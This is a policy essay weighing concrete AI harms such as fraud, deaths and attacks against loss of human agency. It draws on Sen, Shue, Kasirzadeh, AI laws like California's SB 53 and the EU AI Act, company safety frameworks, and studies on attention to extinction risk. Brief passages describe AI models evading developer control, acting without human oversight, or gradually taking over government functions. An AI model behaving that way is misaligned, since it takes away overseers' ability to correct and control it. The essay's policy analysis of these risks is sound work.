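The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that political agency protects people from other harms. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Nearly 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958–61, while the government kept its disastrous policies for three years with no opposition parties in parliament, free newspapers or multiparty elections to challenge them. India had famines under British rule until 1943, but according to Sen they disappeared once it had a free press and a multiparty democracy, even though its economy was in many ways doing worse than China's.

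Sen's explanation is that famines are easy to prevent if a government tries. Their victims are mostly poor people who can't afford food, so the government can save them by offering paid work. Botswana and Zimbabwe avoided famine despite terrible droughts in the early 1980s. Newspapers and opposition parties make starvation hard to ignore, and elections give politicians a reason to act.

People may not miss this protection until something goes wrong. Sen gives the example of Indonesia, where poor people may not have felt the lack of democracy while the economy was growing. When the financial crisis hit in the late 1990s, they could not make themselves heard. A country that handed most of its administration to AI during good years might similarly not notice what it had lost until its first serious crisis.

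Critics dispute how well Sen's rule fits the facts. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) offers the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar as a counterexample and argues that other mechanisms can also prevent famine. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had famines under elected governments. Plümper and Neumayer noted in a 2007 working paper that critics say Sen cannot explain why some autocracies prevent famine deaths.

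Plümper and Neumayer (2009) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that any government, democratic or not, may find it politically rational to do nothing about famine, though they expect famine to kill fewer people in democracies. They argue that inaction in Bihar carried little political risk for the government because the people affected were relatively few and had little political weight. This summary comes from the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), which compares famines with freedom of expression in several countries. The association remains fairly clear for the deadliest famines, though Bihar is an obvious exception.

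Some of the dispute is about what counts as a famine. Sen lists India in 1973 among the successes, but the World Peace Foundation calls that period's crisis in the state of Maharashtra a famine. His rule is probably too absolute, but the criticism doesn't refute the weaker claim that democracies are better at preventing the very worst famines.

The explanation for Bihar suggests that elections mainly protect people whose votes politicians need, so an algorithm that wrongly cuts off benefits to a small, unpopular group could operate for years even in a democracy with a free press.

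Elections also seem to work better against sudden disasters than against everyday suffering. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine about every eight years. Voters and journalists might therefore respond quickly to a chatbot that killed hundreds of teenagers, but much less to a gradual loss of skill. Famine also has a known remedy, whereas a government under strong public pressure to control dangerous AI agents may not know how.

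The philosopher Henry Shue made a more general argument in *Basic Rights* (1980). He calls a right basic if people must enjoy it in order to enjoy any other right. For example, a man has no real right to attend political meetings if thugs can beat him up whenever he tries. Shue also thinks that enjoying a right requires a social guarantee. People fed by a kindly dictator do not enjoy a right to food, because he could change his mind, as the kind master in Pettit's argument could. Shue counts political participation as a basic right partly because people need some influence over their government to make its guarantees reliable.

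Both sides can use this argument, because Shue also counts physical security and subsistence as basic, and subsistence includes adequate food, shelter and basic health care. *Basic Rights as Human Rights in Henry Shue* describes security, subsistence and freedom as essential to using other rights effectively. A contributor to Oxford University Press's blog concludes that "there are no functioning political rights for the prematurely dead". On this view, protecting Bowen Wan's life would also have protected her ability to vote, speak and make her own decisions.

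The philosopher Thomas Pogge and other critics deny that any right is basic in Shue's sense (Yonehara, 2021, *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*). People do seem able to enjoy some rights while lacking others. For instance, a journalist in a violent city may publish freely even though the police can't protect her from burglars. If security helps people enjoy other rights but isn't indispensable to them, its importance depends on how much it helps in each case.

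Shue's argument is also not enough to decide which programme to fund. It may be true that nobody can enjoy any right without some security, but a 5% cut in phone fraud does not make the difference between having security and having none. Likewise, rejecting one AI-written ordinance does not determine whether a town's residents can participate in their government.

### How concrete harms can destroy agency

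Concrete harms that people survive can still reduce their agency. Someone who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice may no longer be able to afford to leave a job or a marriage. A man wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match may stay away from protests where there are cameras. Fraud can also make people distrust genuine calls from relatives, banks and election officials.

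Fear can also weaken political freedom. In the COVID experiments by Alsan and colleagues, people who had just read about overwhelmed hospitals were more willing to give up civil liberties. After a deadly AI-aided attack, voters might similarly accept surveillance they would have rejected a week earlier. Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, so preventing the attack could be one of the better ways to protect political freedom.

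*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops the idea that ordinary harms can build up in this way, contrasting two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. On the accumulative route, many smaller AI harms weaken economies, governments and public trust over time, until a further shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

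Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. She traces such a collapse through four steps:

- a small disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model;
- its spread to other systems that depend on that model;
- growth, as those systems build on the error or feed it back to where it started;
- a threshold beyond which a minor shock changes the whole system abruptly.

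Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and mass surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. The already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. People no longer trust one another or the authorities enough to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

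The blackout is so destructive because earlier harms have left people less able to respond. Kasirzadeh thinks a society becomes less able to correct itself as harms accumulate, so each new disruption is more likely to reinforce existing problems. Sen explains how a lack of political agency allows deaths to continue. On Kasirzadeh's account, harms that continue long enough could also destroy the institutions through which people exercise that agency.

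In her scenario, however, manipulation and surveillance threaten agency from the start and develop alongside theft and job losses. She also describes a political loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Someone who puts agency first could accept her whole scenario and argue for breaking that loop.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, and scientists used international connections to develop vaccines quickly. Because these connections can also help countries recover, they don't by themselves show that a collapse would be permanent.

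Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The network would be useful even if her hypothesis is wrong, but it wouldn't make the hypothesis easy to test. She acknowledges that the hypothesis needs computer simulations and checks against historical data, and she doesn't estimate its probability. Her account makes the accumulative route worth investigating, but it isn't yet evidence that today's frauds and wrongful arrests are leading to a collapse.

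When two harms cause each other, it can be impossible to identify a single source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 100 units of concrete harm do 50 units of damage to institutions, and every 100 units of damage to institutions lead to 60 units of further concrete harm. An initial 100 units of concrete harm then lead to another 30, which lead to another 9, and so on, until the total reaches about 143. Halving either effect, by making institutions less vulnerable to concrete harms or citizens less vulnerable when institutions fail, would reduce the total to about 118.

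If each round of harm were at least as large as the one before, the total would keep growing. Kasirzadeh's threshold is a more complicated version of the same idea. Harm fades below the threshold but keeps causing more harm above it.

In a loop like this, one person can trace the problem to a fraud that destroyed trust in a regulator, and another to the weak regulator that allowed the fraud. Both can be right, but they would still have to find out which part of the loop is easiest to change.

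### Why upstream does not mean first

Even when a harm clearly leads to others, working on it may not be the best use of money. Call the upstream harm U. If the only aim is to reduce the harms downstream, a programme against U is better than a direct programme of the same cost when:

(share of U removed) × (share of downstream harm that runs through U) × (total downstream harm) > harm removed by direct action

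Suppose there are four downstream harms of 100 units each, and removing U completely would prevent 40% of the total, or 160 units. A programme that removes 10% of U would then prevent 16 units. For the same money, a direct programme that removes 30% of one of the four harms would prevent 30 units, almost twice as much. The upstream programme would have to remove about 19% of U to match that (30 ÷ 160). That may be a lot to expect from a programme meant to slow a race between some of the world's richest companies and most powerful states.

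The 40% should include only harm that would disappear if U did. For example, a company might rush out a chatbot to beat a rival, and a patient might die because the chatbot gave her false medical information and a weak regulator failed to intervene. If ending the race, correcting the information or strengthening the regulator would each have saved her, her death counts in full toward all three problems. Campaigners against each problem could then count the same death, so the shares for different upstream harms can add up to far more than 100%. But if the company would have rushed anyway to please its investors, ending the race would not have saved her, and the race's share should exclude her death.

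The result also depends on the other assumptions. The table changes these one at a time and compares each version with the same direct programme, which prevents 30 units.

| Assumption | Harm prevented by removing 10% of U | Share of U the programme must remove to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16 | 19% |
| Eight downstream harms instead of four | 32 | 9% |
| Only 20% of downstream harm runs through U | 8 | 38% |
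| The upstream programme misses the first quarter of the harm because it starts late | 12 | 25% |
| U is also a harm of 200 units in itself | 36 | 8% |

Upstream work looks best when U affects many harms. Jecker and colleagues similarly argue that the most promising policies on existential risks reduce several at once. They suggest that building international solidarity and stronger shared institutions might do more than tackling each danger separately. But a very broad programme may have only a tiny effect on each harm. If a new international body reduced U by 1%, it would prevent just 3.2 units even with eight downstream harms.

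The last row matters most to people who value agency for its own sake. Sen argues that taking part in political life is valuable in itself, as well as a way to prevent disasters, and that public discussion helps people work out what they need. In the original example, anyone who counts U as more than 140 units of harm in itself should prefer the upstream programme, even if it removes only 10% of U. But choosing a value for U brings back the disagreement about how to weigh freedom against lives.

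Direct action usually has the advantage of working sooner. A programme to strengthen courts might take ten years to have any effect, while a better warning on a chatbot could save someone next month. But the upstream programme may last longer. Detroit's rule protects people from one misuse of one technology in one city, whereas independent courts can deal with problems that nobody has foreseen. If a programme to protect the courts lasted twice as long as the direct one and kept preventing harm at the same rate, it would prevent 32 units of harm instead of 16.

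Waiting is also especially dangerous when the upstream harm would remove people's ability to correct it. For example, a legislature can protect the courts only while it still has power of its own. A foundation that plans to address chatbot deaths first and political freedom later has to consider whether anyone will still be able to protect that freedom by then.

Uncertainty weakens the upstream case more often than it helps, because the calculation multiplies several guesses. If enthusiasts' estimates of all three factors are double the true values, the true benefit of the upstream programme is 2 units instead of 16. The direct estimate has only two factors, the size of the harm and the share removed, so the same error would mean a true benefit of 7.5 units instead of 30. The direct programme also tends to produce checkable results.

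Sometimes, though, a funder can choose without resolving the uncertainty. If the share of downstream harm running through U is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, the upstream programme would prevent either 4 or 28 units. Both are below 30, so research into the true share would not change the decision unless the programme could also remove more of U.

The calculation so far assumes that the direct programme will work whatever happens to U. But a rule against wrongful arrests is useless if no court can enforce it. If there is a 20% chance that the courts will fail and eliminate the direct programme's benefit, its expected benefit falls from 30 to 24 units. An upstream programme that cuts the chance of failure by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, restores only 0.6 of the 6 lost units. But if 40 such direct programmes depend on the same courts, it restores 24 units in total, as much as another direct programme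 would add.

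## Which harms do laws and company safety rules put first?

Legislatures and companies have already had to choose which harms their binding rules cover. American laws on the most advanced AI measure harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. European law also covers harms to rights and society. Some newer rules deal with manipulation and emotional dependence, but none of these laws or rules is about gradual disempowerment.

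### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation, gives the definition on which most of the law depends. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

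- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm the model did not materially contribute to. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

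SB 53 gives priority to sudden disasters and leaves out many other concrete harms. Its definition would cover a biological attack that killed 51 people, but not 1,000 deaths over five years from chatbots' medical advice, because each death would be a separate incident and bad medical advice is not on the definition's list.

The clause on evading control comes closest to protecting human agency, but it applies only if people or property could be harmed on that scale. It would not cover an AI system that slowly took over running a state's welfare offices, with everyone's permission and no injuries. It also would not cover a federal government that legally used AI to watch its citizens, although such surveillance is one way to concentrate power.

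New York has adopted almost the same definition. Its RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act instead uses "catastrophic risk", with California's figures and the same general categories of conduct. The thresholds for computing power and revenue also match California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

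Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also sets the bar at more than 50 people and takes effect on the same day as New York's act. It is the first of the three to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Although the law is meant to prevent catastrophes, it also stops local governments from regulating AI themselves (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), which takes a little political power away from towns.

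These three laws, which critics say ignore everyday harms, are only part of American AI law. Most other state laws and bills on AI concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Those subjects cover much of what Hanna and Bender want governments to deal with first.

### Rights and society in European law

The EU's AI Act covers "systemic risk", which it defines without a number of deaths. A systemic risk comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities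 if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

A definition this broad gives a developer little idea of what to test. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, narrows it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

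Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble California's list. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code lists damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as reasons for concern about manipulation, so a developer has to consider threats to autonomy and political power even if nobody would die.

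Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health, to democratic processes, and from the concentration of power. But a developer has to assess these in depth only if it decides that its model poses them, and it is unlikely to conclude that its own success concentrates too much power.

Even the clause on manipulation doesn't cover cases like Kingsland, because ChatGPT's offer of the next document was not aimed at changing Lee Spell's mind.

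### Manipulation and dependence

Other rules apply to individual products and deal more directly with autonomy and relationships. The table shows what four of them require. China's requirements come from the December 2025 draft, and the final wording may differ in detail.

| Rule | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative systems | Nobody may sell or use AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting age, disability or poverty, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely | In force since February 2025; fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
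| China's measures on human-like AI services | Providers may not aim to replace users' social contacts, control their minds or make them addicted. They must remind users to pause after two hours, and a person must take over if a user threatens suicide | In force since July 2026 |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Operators need a procedure for suicidal users. They must remind children every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and must shield them from sexual content | In force since January 2026; injured users can sue |
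| New York's law on AI companions | Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a person | In force since November 2025 |

The EU ban on manipulative AI protects people's ability to make an informed decision, which is close to a definition of autonomy. But it applies only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Commission's guidelines count psychological, physical and financial harm. The ban would cover a chatbot that used guilt to empty a man's bank account, but probably not one that used guilt to keep him talking for ten more minutes.

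Before passing California's SB 243, legislators removed its main protection against dependence but kept its rules on suicide, sexual content and reminders. The removed provision would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines to keep people playing.

An inspector can easily check whether a companion app reminds users every three hours that it is a machine, but the reminder may not do much. Light users, like most of those in the trial by Fang and colleagues, would never see it. Heavy users would, but most of them presumably know already that their companion is a machine.

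China's draft goes furthest because it bars providers from aiming to make users dependent. It also forbids content that endangers national security and requires providers to train on data that reflects "core socialist values". Rules like these can protect a user's autonomy from a company while strengthening the government's control over what the user reads. People who put human agency first would have good reason to welcome the rule on dependence and oppose the rules on content and training data.

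### The risks that AI companies track

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion from December 2023 alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models' autonomy. The version of April 2025 set five tests for the capabilities it would track:

- plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm;
- measurable: evaluations can follow the capability closely;
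- severe: the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: people could not have done the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Three areas passed: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

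Persuasion is unlikely to fail the second test, because Hackenburg and colleagues showed that it is quite easy to measure. It is more likely to fail the test of severity, because an election can be stolen without killing anyone or destroying any property. Even a slow loss of agency would pass the last test if nobody could reverse it. But permanent rule by a few people would still fail the test of severity if the rulers kept everyone safe and the economy growing.

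In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, much the same capability, from its own framework. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, but only if this could reasonably lead to harm "at severe scale".

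Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined catastrophic risk much as OpenAI did, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model. The 2024 version acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in the company's commitments. The 2025 version's formal thresholds covered weapons and AI's ability to do AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety plans and risk reports.

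The companies also have rules outside these frameworks. OpenAI, for example, still had rules on political persuasion after April 2025. But a capability covered by a framework can delay or prevent a model's release, while a usage policy mainly governs what customers do with the model afterwards.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the AI developers to the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They used the list of 24 risks from the Delphi study, which several of them also ran. They collected 539 public documents, such as annual reports and ethics policies, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model sorted the passages by risk, and people checked every result. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it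 described no response.

Among the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The table shows some results for the top 100 and for the 13 of them that develop general-purpose AI.

| Risk | Top 100 companies | General-purpose AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 46% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 69% |
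| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 23% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 15% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 31% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% |

The figure for human creativity may not be a real exception. That category includes the worry that people will stop valuing human skill, but most of the published examples are about copyright. Disney and Qualcomm warn that the law may not protect work made with AI. The trading company Itochu comes closer to loss of meaning, describing how imitations of performers' voices damage their creative work as well as their income.

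Only four companies acknowledged loss of human agency. IBM warned that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically and make their own choices. Salesforce gave a much narrower example, an AI that might send emails before a sales manager has approved them. The Delphi experts had rated finance as extremely vulnerable to loss of human agency, yet none of the 21 financial companies in the top 100 mentioned it.

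Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to everyone else. The statements on cyberattacks fit this well, since PepsiCo and T-Mobile, for example, write about attacks on themselves. But companies write annual reports for investors, so the reports focus more on what might move the share price than on what staff worry about. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock market.

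A company may act on a risk without naming it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure was for, so the study can't show what they do about threats to human agency. For example, "human oversight" might keep people in charge of decisions or just catch errors before a customer sees them.

### How developers rank the risks of their own agents

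For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people at IBM who build AI agents for users (the title refers to the agency of the AI agents). Each developer ranked five risks they had already rated as relevant to their product and explained the order.

Developers prioritized risks mainly for product and business reasons. Fourteen gave a risk higher priority if it could spoil the agent's work, 13 if it could drive users away, 12 if it could cause failures after launch and 11 if it could break regulations. They gave much less attention to job losses and privacy. One developer gave low priority to the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, a threat to autonomy, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

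Responsibility was often unclear. Fifteen of the 35 people described risks that came from another team's work or that they considered someone else's job. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and left regulatory matters to the organisation. This resembles gradual disempowerment on a small scale, because each person makes a reasonable decision about one component, but nobody is responsible for the result.

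Yet commercial motives sometimes protected human control. Seven developers made their agents ask for approval or let users revise the plan. Their aim was to prevent costly mistakes, but users still made the final decision. These controls are likely to last only while agents make enough mistakes to justify the delay, and by the time agents rarely fail, people may have lost the ability to do the work without them.

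The developers all worked for one company and had already dealt with risks in their products, so they were probably more alert to risks than most developers. Their teams had few occasions to raise harms that went beyond a single product, though Lee and colleagues don't claim that the developers were unaware of those harms.

### Why do rules favour sudden, countable harms?

One explanation is that a threshold needs something to count. This explains the numbers in SB 53, but a law can use a numerical threshold to decide who is covered and a broader description to decide which harms they must consider, as the EU does with its threshold of 10^25 operations. Rule-makers also don't simply prefer whatever is easiest to count. SB 53 excludes separate deaths from bad medical advice, though they are as countable as deaths in an attack. Companies acknowledge discrimination most often, although it is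 hard to measure, and hardly mention dangerous capabilities, which could kill many people. Lee and colleagues found developers who gave a risk higher priority because nobody fully understood how to reduce it, whereas Anthropic gave poor understanding as a reason to leave persuasion out.

Liability explains company disclosures better, since discrimination already has victims who can bring costly lawsuits. Liability also explains why California lets an injured user sue the operator of a companion chatbot, and perhaps why the EU ban on manipulation requires significant harm. But it doesn't explain SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because the attorney general can fine a developer that fails to publish its framework or misleads the public about that risk even if no one has been harmed.

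Companies may also accept duties they can already meet. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, and the law made this compulsory. Those frameworks were about mass death and huge financial losses, so the law covers the same kinds of harm, though with a much lower threshold. The industry did not get everything it wanted. A California State Assembly analysis listed the trade group TechNet as opposed to the bill unless it was amended, with a warning that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

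Laws and company frameworks may resemble each other simply because both follow expert opinion. That would explain why weapons and cyberattacks are on nearly every list, but not why power centralization is absent, since the Delphi panel ranked it near the top. Companies have an obvious interest in leaving it out. Legislators may leave it out because a law against concentrated power would have to specify how much power is too much, and for whom.

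Slow social change also lacks an obvious office to deal with it. California's developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Such offices are suited to explosions and cyberattacks, but they seem poorly suited to problems like a council no longer understanding its own ordinances. Legislators can create a new office if they want one, as New York did inside its Department of Financial Services to run the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so the lack of an office is probably more a result of low priority than a cause of it.

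Free speech protections may explain the treatment of manipulation better than any of these. The US Constitution protects most persuasion, including much misleading political speech, so an American law like the EU code's clause on manipulation would likely be challenged in court. That would help explain why European and Chinese rules cover manipulation while the three state laws on frontier models do not. It can't explain the treatment of power centralization, and it can't explain OpenAI's decision on persuasion either, since a private company is free to test its own models for anything.

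### In defence of narrow laws

If a legislature banned AI that "reduces human agency", developers couldn't know in advance whether they were breaking the law. Kingsland's residents could argue that ChatGPT had reduced their agency, and Spell could answer that it had given him time for more important decisions. A regulator could then pick which companies to punish, and a government could use a law meant to protect people's political power as an excuse to control AI companies and concentrate power.

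SB 53 is meant to avoid this kind of uncertainty, at least about which developers it covers. When the state's technology department recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers some evidence that narrow duties are easier to enforce. It requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to civic discourse and elections, a broad duty about political agency. But the first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, was for a misleading blue tick, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Investigators could check all of these without deciding how healthy public debate was.

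This is a good argument for narrow duties but a weaker one for limiting them to deaths and financial losses. California can enforce SB 53 before a catastrophe happens because the law mostly requires companies to publish, report and tell the truth. A legislature could write similar duties about human agency. It could require a city to state which ordinances an AI drafted and how much the council changed them, or require the makers of companion apps to publish how many users try to leave and fail. An inspector could check compliance with either rule without a legal definition of agency.

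Requiring companies to publish information can also produce a lot of empty text, and some already describe safety measures without naming a risk. Saeri and colleagues hope AI reporting will follow the example of climate reporting. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to include their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. But emissions can be compared across reports because they are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, while human agency has no agreed unit. Like SB 53, which leaves out most of the ways AI could kill someone, the first useful law on human agency would therefore probably cover only a small, checkable part of it, such as AI-drafted ordinances.

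## Does work on one kind of harm come at the expense of the other?

Work on preventing concrete harms such as mass deaths and work on protecting human agency could compete for legislators' time and research funding. So far there is little evidence that they compete for public attention or money, but some policies do force a choice because they reduce one harm while increasing the other.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

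In 2023 many critics of the *Statement on AI Risk* complained that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, but few explained how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, offered an explanation. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders pay for what they have prioritized. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so they tend to focus on one subject. If extinction becomes a global priority, it will therefore draw laws, research and money away from other problems, and rules designed for a future superintelligence may not suit the problems people already have.

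Attention is limited, so attention to one kind of harm displaces something, but not necessarily attention to the other kind. A news story about rogue AI may replace one about football, and its readers may become more curious about AI in hiring. Richards and colleagues also claim that the effect runs only one way, so that work on known harms doesn't weaken work on extinction. They think that tackling a present problem such as AI-powered manipulation would also remove a step towards catastrophe. They may be right about what the work achieves, but competition for attention runs both ways, because a committee that spends its year on deepfakes has as little time left for other issues as one that spends it on superintelligence.

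Their list of present dangers includes mass surveillance, manipulation and the concentration of wealth and power. So they argue against putting extinction first, but leave open whether fraud should come before threats to human agency.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about immediate harms such as biased decisions, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing uniform. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact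 would be.

The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed these ratings. A dash means that the article gives no result.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
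| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted p = 0.051). It did not reappear in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of just one. People worried more about immediate harms whichever headlines they had read.

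This is good evidence that people who hear about extinction don't stop caring about discrimination. But people can rate every harm as a serious concern, while a legislature has time to address only some of them. A senator could be just as concerned about discrimination after a briefing on superintelligence and still give her committee's only free afternoon to superintelligence. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

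*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage focuses more on tangible harms to society than research papers on AI risk do. Misuse by malicious actors was the second most common type of risk in the news and the third most common in the papers, and misinformation was also more prominent in the news. Editors were clearly covering present harms, though they might have covered them even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

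Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They propose campaigning on concrete harms instead. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

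### What governments did

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs of distraction in politics and business. They broke the argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
- it helps companies steer discussion towards future risks;
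- it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction was causing it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long been prominent in policy debates, where they usually played down risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk but signed others against deepfakes.

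Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a review by Grunewald from 2023, when concern about extinction had just reached the headlines. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on present harms continued to win grants. The UK's AI Safety Summit emphasised extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than the loss of local habitats.

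They conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported", but accept that there may be some trade-offs. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The evidence is also incomplete, because attention to present harms can grow and still be less than it would otherwise have been.

Some of it is also now out of date. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk. But Newsom also signed the law on companion chatbots that autumn, so California legislated on both kinds of harm in one session.

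### Who pays for what

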